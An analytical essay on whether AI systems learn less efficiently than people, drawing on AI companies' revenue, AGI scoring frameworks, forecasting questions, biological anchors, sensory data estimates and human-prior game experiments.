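AI companies' revenue shows that customers will pay a great deal for systems that learn inefficiently. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

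Those numbers come from the registration statement Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Such filings normally contain audited annual accounts and unaudited figures for later quarters, so the 2025 total is probably audited and the 2026 figures probably are not.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because the company has no public accounts. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story that also relies on unnamed people, puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

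The annualised figure adds revenue from active subscriptions to recent usage projected over a year. An earlier figure of about $70 billion was too high on this basis. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the difference partly to accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic have also calculated revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

The cost argument requires revenue to cover training as well as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's filing, analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), gives some evidence on this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. After also paying for partner fees and marketing, it had $10.8 billion left, or about 66% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that computing for training,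 research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion. On that estimate, the $10.8 billion covered this computing and left up to $4.9 billion for staff and other costs.

This fits the cost argument well, but training is not a one-off expense for Anthropic, because a competitor's better model can make its own outdated even if customers' tasks stay the same. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion and it had an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company blames this mainly on expensive short-term computing, and that the expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was much larger, at $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

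Expert data has become an industry. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026) reported. Mercor's competitor Handshake has annualised AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion before it pays its contractors, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

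Companies also buy simulated workplaces and other environments for reinforcement learning. Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year.

Patel is right to treat this spending as a sign of how badly models learn, but it is small compared with the revenue it helps to produce. If Anthropic alone had paid everything that Mercor received from AI model companies in those six months, it would have spent less than 4% of its revenue.

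Customers are increasing their use of these systems. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before.

However, customers are paying for more than what the models learned in training. When a company gives a model its private code, the model has to use in-context learning to work with material it has probably never seen. The revenue therefore shows that a system can be valuable without learning as efficiently as a person, but not that it would be equally valuable if it couldn't adapt at all.

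### Adoption and returns

In a survey described in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), 64% of AI leaders called their returns so far very positive, but 66% expected full returns to take at least three years. Nine in ten companies scored below 25 out of 100 on the survey's Agentic Edge Index, and even at the most advanced companies, AI did not yet operate independently on a wide scale.

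The models' slow learning could explain some of the expected delay, since every company has procedures that were not in the training data. But just over half of the executives in the PYMNTS survey said that people, processes and culture held AI back more than the technology did. New technology often takes years to affect earnings because companies have to reorganise their work around it, and they would have to do that even if models learned as quickly as people. The delay is therefore some evidence against rapid transformation, but only weak evidence that sample efficiency is the obstacle.

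The differences between industries fit the cost argument better. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter's review of the customer case studies in Anthropic's filing, finds the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but poor elsewhere. Software has a vast supply of public examples, and a program can often check the answers, so training for it in advance is relatively cheap. The case studies are a small, promotional sample, though, and customers in other industries may have started later.

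Anthropic's current revenue is far from an economic transformation when compared with its own estimate of its market. Its filing, as Cabot Wealth quotes it, values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025. A year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, or about 0.17% of that. Customers may gain more from the models than they pay for them, but even a gain of ten times the price would be less than 2% of the value of knowledge work.

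## The view that learning is one condition among several

The view between these two positions is that a general AI must be able to learn, but must also know a good deal, reason, perceive and remember. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes an early example, a description of AGI that required systems to have some self-understanding, self-control and skill at varied problems, and to be able to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created.

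On this view, no single learning rate can define AGI, because a learner's rate varies by subject. Someone may pick up languages quickly and mathematics slowly. A high rate is also of little use on its own. A person with severe amnesia might learn a card game in the evening and forget it by the next morning. The evening's learning would still get full credit under Chollet's formula, which measures what a learner needs to reach a skill and not how long the skill lasts.

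### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts its tests from those psychologists give to people, and takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

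| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

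"Speed" here means doing simple things quickly, such as reading or reacting to a signal. It has nothing to do with learning speed.

Learning falls mainly under long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the capability to continually learn new information. A tester might ask the system how a novel draft it read yesterday ends, or ask it to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all three parts of this ability: linking unrelated facts, remembering the gist of events and recalling things word for word.

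Learning also plays a smaller part in on-the-spot reasoning. Working out a rule from examples is worth 4%, and GPT-5 scored 2%. Adapting to feedback is worth 1%, and GPT-5 scored 0%. The example given for adapting to feedback is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and hears only whether each choice was right.

Many of the storage examples involve something the system has met only once, so they require a kind of sample efficiency. But none of the ten scores measures a learning curve. A system could remember every conversation perfectly and still need a thousand times as much practice as a person to play a new game well, and the total score would not reflect this.

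GPT-5 could partly make up for its lack of long-term memory storage by taking very long inputs, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of working memory in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who judges AI by results would care only whether the workaround completes the task.

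The zeros are the scores of two models, one from 2023 and one from 2025. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed scores for only these two, so it doesn't show whether newer models do better.

### Does a list hide the condition that matters?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on processing speed would earn nine points towards its total even if it stored no memories. Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could be called generally intelligent. If he is right, a total of 57% is misleading, because it suggests that the system is more than halfway to general intelligence when it lacks something essential.

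The objection has less force against the definition itself. Since AGI requires 100%, a system with no long-term storage can't qualify, however good it is at everything else. The weights affect only scores below 100%, which people use to judge progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point about progress. They note that a system with a 90% total and no storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. GPT-5's profile shows full marks in mathematics and none in storage, which they call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The total hides that weakness, and a single learning rate would have hidden the strength in mathematics.

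One could also change how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with averages that penalise weak abilities, including the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-5's scores on the four parts of working memory, as percentages of the maximum, were 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is about 44, but the paper gives a geometric mean of only 1.9. (With a true zero it would be zero, so the calculation evidently puts a tiny number in its place.)

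This method overcorrects when a score is near zero. A strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten ability scores is 0%. If GPT-5 had just 1% of the required storage ability, the total would be 39%, and perfect storage would raise it only to 61%. Most of the improvement would come from the first 1%, which seems wrong for a system that still forgot 99% of what it was told. The separate scores are more informative than either average.

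### Learning in Google DeepMind's frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, first presented in 2023, compares a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include "metacognitive" tasks, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as learning new skills. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults is a "competent AGI", one at the 90th is an "expert AGI", and one that beats everybody is superintelligent. The 2025 update still put existing systems below the competent level, at "emerging AGI".

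Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random, which makes skilled adults a sensible baseline for work. They are less suited to measuring learning, because a skilled accountant, for example, has already learned accountancy. A fair test of learning would compare the system with trainees, or with accountants learning something new.

The company's 2026 framework lists learning as one of ten abilities, alongside others such as perception, attention, memory and reasoning. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the post that introduced the framework, defines learning as "acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction" and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. Separating the two is useful because a system can fail at one but not the other.

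In the proposed test, researchers give AI systems tasks for each ability, using questions they have kept out of the training data. They give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Then they place each system's result for each ability within the distribution of human results.

The framework's comparison of machines' learning with people's could become a test of sample efficiency if people and machines received the same lesson and the same amount of practice. Its definition of learning doesn't require this, and "experience and instruction" could mean ten examples or ten million. Google named learning as one of the five abilities with the largest gap in existing tests and launched a public competition to design better ones. As of March 2026, the framework specified how to make the comparison, but good tests for it were still lacking.

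The result also depends on which people the system is compared with. A system might learn a new bookkeeping method better than the median adult, who may have no interest in bookkeeping, but worse than the median trainee accountant. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their baseline, but few such adults would get full marks, which require high proficiency in every ability tested.

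### Practice limits in forecasts

Forecasters need more exact wording than this, because somebody must eventually rule on whether an event has happened. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. One unified system must meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
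- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test common sense through ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after "less than 100 hours of real-time play", using only the screen and the standard controls.

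Two of the four therefore limit how much the system may practise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to find keys and avoid traps, and rewards are so rare that a program pressing buttons at random learns almost nothing. The condition limits hours of play but not what the system may have read about the game. The SAT condition limits the number of SAT exams used in training, but explicitly allows training on other mathematics problems. A model pretrained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so the strongest models could fail this condition on a technicality while solving the mathematics easily.

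*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal essay about an AI system that operates a computer, identifies the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition as the reason the question remains open, and considers it resolved "in spirit" since 2020. That is too generous if learning is a real part of general intelligence, but the essay does point to a problem with the forecast. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the date at August 2028. They were forecasting four particular tests, and the date could move by years just because no developer has a leading model play an old video game under the right conditions.

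A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes. The median forecast was June 2025 in March 2025 and 29 April 2026 by that November. Both dates have now passed. The March forecast also put a quarter of the probability before July 2024, which had already passed, so some forecasters had evidently not updated their answers. These dates deserve little weight because the question had only about 60 participants.

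The AI Impacts surveys of researchers also contain practice limits. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which asked 352 researchers in 2016 when various milestones would be feasible. The full wording of the Atari milestone limits play to 20 minutes and allows "no game specific knowledge". The second condition rules out a model that has read a guide to the game, but apparently not one that has learned from other games how keys, ladders and enemies tend to work.

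Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of the 2016 forecasts, gives the dates for two related milestones and counts both as unmet at the time.

| Milestone | Practice allowed | Date with an even chance, from the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Beat novices on half of Atari games | 20 minutes a game | 2021 |
| Play a randomly selected game as well as a novice | Less than 10 minutes | 2026 |
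| Beat the best Go players | About 50,000 games, as many as they have played | Mid-2024 |

Such dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the survey instead asked for the probability of the Atari milestone by fixed years, the answers implied a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, researchers still gave the milestone at least an even chance within ten years, and the predicted date was earlier than in 2022. That round repeated every old milestone, whether or not it had been reached, so including the Atari milestone does not show that it was still unmet.

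It is unclear whether anyone has met the Atari milestone. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, even if none has tried. The 20-minute limit therefore applies only to play, and a laboratory may also use months of engineering and any amount of computation. The survey also does not seem to define a novice. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, averaged about 1.9 times a professional tester's score on 26 games after two hours of play on each. If its scores rose steadily from the start, it would have reached about a third of the tester's score after 20 minutes, which might or might not beat a novice. An average can also hide failure on many individual games, so this result is at best weak evidence that the milestone has been met.

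AI Impacts' *Atari early* explains that the tester's scores came after about two hours of practice on each game. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten that human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. AI Impacts thought this was probably enough to meet a different milestone, outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, which has no practice limit. The comparison shows how much the limit matters, since without one DeepMind could meet the milestone by giving its agent enough play.

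Newer forecasts use longer games and count the hours of play. *hurtling through 2026*, a post reviewing predictions for the year, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the post describes as not far off a typical ten-year-old's time. The post also sets a harder target, a win rate in the card game *Slay the Spire 2* comparable to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

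The post then argues that Claude learned *Pokémon* more efficiently than a child, because a child's brain may do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second while a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> for each token. This comparison counts only the computation during the game, leaving out the model's pretraining and the child's first ten years of life.

### A lifetime of learning as a computing budget

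Ajeya Cotra counted the earlier years too. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she looked for comparisons in biology. One of them, the lifetime anchor, supposes that training a transformative system would take roughly as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a billion seconds of life, or about 32 years, comes to:

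10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. It assumes that developers could find a way of learning about as efficient as a child's, but the systems of the time needed far more data than people. The amount of computation also seemed suspiciously small. OpenAI had already used about a third of it to train GPT-3, so if a lifetime's computation were enough, one would expect AI in 2020 to have been much closer to transforming the economy.

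Developers have since trained models with well over 10<sup>24</sup> operations without causing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This counts against the simplest version of the anchor, though not decisively, because Cotra treated each anchor as a wide range of possible amounts of computation.

She put most of the weight on estimates that start with a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use experience with machine learning to work out how much data it would need. In these estimates, poor sample efficiency makes transformative AI more expensive and delays it, but a system doesn't have to learn at any particular speed. Her largest anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. That is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lifetime figure, and the choice between them depends largely on how much of what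 people know at birth a machine has to learn from scratch.

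## How much of the human lead is knowledge people already have?

People may need less practice than machines because they learn better, or because they know more before they start. If the reason is mainly prior knowledge, a machine with similar knowledge should learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, but if people learn better, that machine would still be slower.

### The gap in words

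Language is the easiest place to measure the gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day, the total by age 18 is:

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

This may be somewhat high. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong uses a figure of about 100 million words by age 12, but notes that recordings of adult speech around young children would suggest only tens of millions.

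The same essay lists the training data of several well-known open models from 2024 and 2025, which ranged from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these totals by 200 million gives ratios of about 75,000 to 200,000. At two words for every three tokens, the ratios in words are about 50,000 to 130,000, so 100,000 is a fair round figure.

Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold". He assumes that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion, five times as much as the largest corpus on the list. Companies with closed models rarely publish how much data they train on, so he could be right about some of them, but the published figures support a ratio about a tenth as large.

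The psychologist Frank (2023) estimated a gap of a thousand to a hundred thousand times, using models from 2020 and 2022 that had less training data. One explanation he considers is that children start with innate constraints, perhaps in how their brains are wired. Another is that they see, hear and touch the things that words refer to.

None of these ratios compares learners who reach the same level of skill. A large model trained on trillions of words also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which is more than any 18-year-old knows. Some experiments avoid this problem by training models on only as many words as a child hears.

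### Counting the senses

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and now runs the company AMI Labs, argues that children receive at least as much data as language models, mostly through their eyes. In slides from a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) estimated a four-year-old's visual data as follows:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 57.6 million waking seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

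LeCun put a language model's training text at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, so the child had received over 50 times as much. LeCun (2025) cut the estimate for the eye to a tenth, at one byte per second for each optic nerve fibre, and used a larger body of text. This gave 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> for the model. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) repeats these figures, and according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now describes the two amounts as about the same.

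Measurements support the lower rate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed moving natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Average rates for the different cell types ranged from 6 to 13 bits per second. A human eye has about a million such cells, so at roughly 10 bits per second each, it would send about 10 million bits per second. The researchers extrapolated from guinea pigs to people and treated the cells as independent, even though neighbouring cells send some of the same information.

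Measurements in other animals are similar. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second in awake mice. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects results ranging from about 2 bits per second in rabbits watching flashing spots to 21 in some guinea pig cells. LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second is well above all of these.

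The LessWrong essay uses 10 bits per second to compare a 12-year-old with a model. It multiplies one eye's output by only 1.2 to cover both, because the two eyes see mostly the same things, and assumes 200 million waking seconds. For text, it counts 4 bits per token, an estimate of the information that can't be predicted from the surrounding words.

Child: 12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

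Text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits

The child therefore receives about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the model receives from text. This probably overstates the child's intake, because much of what a child sees is the same kitchen and street every day. The calculation removes predictable material from the text but not this long-term repetition from the visual data.

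The result also depends heavily on where the rate is measured. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* derives the larger number from the 6 million colour-detecting cones in one eye, at about 270 bits per second each. *The restless brain* gives lower estimates for the optic nerve and for the layer of the visual cortex that receives its signals. The table applies each rate to the same 200 million seconds and compares the total with the same text.

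| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age 12, compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerve, at 10 bits per fibre | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1 million | About the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | One-eightieth |
| Behaviour | 10 | One 80,000th |

The optic nerve is the most sensible place to measure visual input, because the brain cannot learn from detail the eye has already discarded, and any compression after that point is part of the learner's work. Even so, the two estimates for the nerve differ by a factor of 12.

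Patel gets a very different result by counting tokens. He estimates that all the senses together provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens still gets 400 times as much data as a person. This count is more arbitrary than a count of bits, because engineers choose the size of a token and could divide a second of video into a few dozen or many thousands. But a count of bits gives unimportant detail, such as the flickering of leaves, the same weight as important information, such as a mother's face.

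If the amount of visual data mattered most, developers could simply supply it. LeCun notes in his slides that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, equal to half an hour of YouTube uploads. He also describes V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's total. He credits such systems with some common sense about how objects behave, but doesn't claim that they understand the world as a child does. A child may still learn something from moving around and handling things that a system cannot learn from recordings.

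### People born blind or deaf

Patel points out that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The example of blind people suggests that children don't need all this visual data to become intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, but the claim seems likely, since a deaf child can follow a signed conversation only while watching it.

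Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks learning algorithms much better than today's remain to be found, made a similar objection in reply to the LessWrong essay. He recalled, without checking, that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and said the way to calculate this figure is controversial. He argued that anyone who compares children with models on sensory data should include blind and deafblind people in the same table.

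Suppose one does. If vision provides 15 times as much information as a model's text and is 99% of the total, a blind 12-year-old's senses provide about 0.15 times as much as the text. The child has then learned from less information than the model and is again more sample-efficient. The guess in the LessWrong essay, however, is that the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child still receives about 15 times as much information as the model. Nobody in the exchange gives measurements that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

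The argument is strong against the idea that people are intelligent because of how much they see, but weaker against the idea that some contact with the physical world is important. A blind child still picks things up, drops them, walks into furniture and learns that objects stay where people put them. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a child who sees a striped, horse-shaped animal and hears the word "zebra". The child already divides the world into animals, objects and actions, so they only need to attach the new word to an existing idea. A child could form ideas like these by touch, perhaps from a fairly small amount of experience.

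### What a genome can store

Another possibility is that evolution did much of the learning before birth. People sometimes compare evolution to a model's pretraining and a newborn to a pretrained network, but the size of the genome counts against this comparison.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

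Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took a whole byte, but the lower figure strengthens his argument. He notes that the files for leading models are terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections between neurons, by the LessWrong essay's figure, so the genome has one bit for every 25,000 connections, and it also has to describe the rest of the body. Evolution therefore can't have set the strength of each connection the way pretraining sets a model's parameters.

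Patel suggests that evolution instead found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings such as a network's size and how strongly each experience changes it, and a loss function defines what the network is trained to improve. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. In a person, these would include hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people's approval. Both the hyperparameters and the loss functions would fit easily in a small genome.

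Some evidence from machines suggests that drives such as curiosity can help. DeepMind's Atari program Agent57 received extra reward for reaching situations it had not seen before, which helped it on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It still needed a vast amount of play, so curiosity alone does not explain how quickly humans learn such games.

A genome can also encode brain structure, and a small amount of structure may save a great deal of learning. The genome can specify a wiring pattern once, and the body can repeat it across millions of cells. An expectation that objects move as wholes, for example, takes little space to encode, but a child born with it doesn't have to learn this separately for cups, dogs and buses.

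The figure of 0.75 gigabytes is also not obviously small compared with what a person learns. Scientific American reports a calculation by Zheng and Meister that everything a person can learn in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. At their estimated rate of 10 bits per second, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in less than half a gigabyte by age 18. Their rate is disputed, and it describes behaviour better than it describes what the brain stores. But a comparison with a model's terabytes assumes that people need to store as much as models do.

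The genome argument therefore rules out inheriting a large number of facts, but a small amount of inherited information could still give people a large advantage. That information could be prior knowledge, such as an expectation about how objects behave, or a better way of learning, such as a rule for changing connections between neurons after a surprise.

### What happens when people lose their familiar cues

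Researchers can test how much prior knowledge matters by making it useless and seeing how much slower people become. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with a simple platform game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and take it to a door. The experimenters told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but did not tell them the goal.

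They then changed how the game looked but kept its layout and rules. In one version, the key, door, monster and spikes became plain coloured blocks. In another, decoy blocks covered every platform, so players couldn't tell where the real objects were. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
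| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (for example, ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | About 20 | 40 |

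Two further changes, turning the screen on its side and reversing the arrow keys, each raised the time to about three minutes.

Knowing what a key looks like helped. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Broader expectations helped more, particularly that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. With all visual cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty.

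To check whether the altered screens were harder for any player to make sense of, Dubey and colleagues gave similarly altered versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed almost twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Most of the human slowdown therefore seems to come from lost knowledge.

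In a still simpler game, people took about 3,000 moves with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program took about 4 million in both cases. Removing the familiar pictures therefore cut the human lead by only about half, from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

People took 20 minutes to solve the version with every visual cue hidden, or about 65,000 moves if they moved at the same rate as in the simpler game. The program needed some 60 times as many moves to solve the simpler game, and programs of this kind could not solve the full game. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for a factor of at least ten in this experiment, but people who could not use much of that knowledge were still far ahead of a 2018 program.

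Part of the remaining lead also comes from prior knowledge. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard to finish themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Experiments like this can give only a minimum for how much prior knowledge contributes, because nobody can remove all of an adult's knowledge.

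Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in what looked like empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions

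The reverse experiment gives a machine the kind of knowledge that people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program with built-in assumptions that a game consists of objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, that they affect one another on contact and that some of them pursue goals.

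EMPA looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen so far. It scores each candidate by Bayes' rule:

probability of the rules, given the observations ∝ probability of the observations, given the rules × prior probability of the rules

The system gives every candidate set of rules the same prior probability, but considers only rules that it can write in a simple language for describing games. It then plans ways to cause contacts it has not yet observed, such as pushing a blue block into a red one. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates the results of possible moves and chooses a plan that should win.

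Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which were variants of 27 basic ones. Each game had between four and six levels, and 20 people played each game. Both the people and the programs saw objects only as plain blocks in different colours, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its picture. The score rewarded both progress and speed:

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ moves used)

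By this formula, a player who wins all five levels in 500 moves scores 0.01. A player who wins four of them in 100,000 moves scores 0.000032, about 300 times less.

On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people. It did better than people on about two-thirds of the games and worse on about a third. Double DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning program that starts with no such knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could finish within 500 moves, while Double DQN took 100,000 moves to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

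The gap was so wide partly because people usually finished within 1,000 moves, a point at which programs such as Double DQN are still pressing buttons at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they used Double DQN to show how much human-like knowledge might help, not as a serious model of human learning.

EMPA's success shows that a small amount of the right knowledge can replace a huge amount of practice. For games with ten kinds of object, its language can describe more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> sets of rules. If each observation ruled out half of the remaining sets, about 125 observations would still be enough to find the right one. A genome could hold a scheme of this size many times over, which makes it more plausible that people owe much of their lead to inherited expectations.

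However, EMPA's assumptions fit the games unusually well. Most of the games came from a competition whose designers wrote them in the same language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the correct rules were always among those hypotheses, or close to one of them. EMPA also received a symbolic description of the objects and their positions, while people had to work from the screen. People can't count on such a close match between their assumptions and a new task when they move from, say, video games to cooking, and Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether EMPA's approach would work with a looser match.

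EMPA's success also depended on how it explored and planned. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its directed exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning method, it failed to win many of the games. Knowing that contact between objects has consequences is useful mainly to a learner that can decide which contact to try next and plan how to reach it. A reader of the LessWrong essay cited EMPA as evidence that ordinary learning methods can match people once they have informative prior knowledge. This is right for these games, but EMPA's exploration and planning were carefully designed around that knowledge, and the result provides little evidence about whether neural networks could acquire the same knowledge.

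### The data needed for each further skill

A pretrained language model already has prior knowledge. If such knowledge explained the whole human lead, the model should need about as much further data as an educated person to learn something new. Patel argues that it needs far more. Even if one excuses the trillions of tokens used in pretraining as catching up with evolution, he says, pretrained models still need a hundred professors to teach them a new programming language, while an educated person does not.

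This is a better argument than the ratio of words, because it concerns marginal efficiency and pointing to a person's earlier experience doesn't answer it. But Patel's evidence is mostly the amount of expert data that AI companies buy, which shows that more data helps but doesn't show how few examples a model would need to reach the level of a competent beginner.

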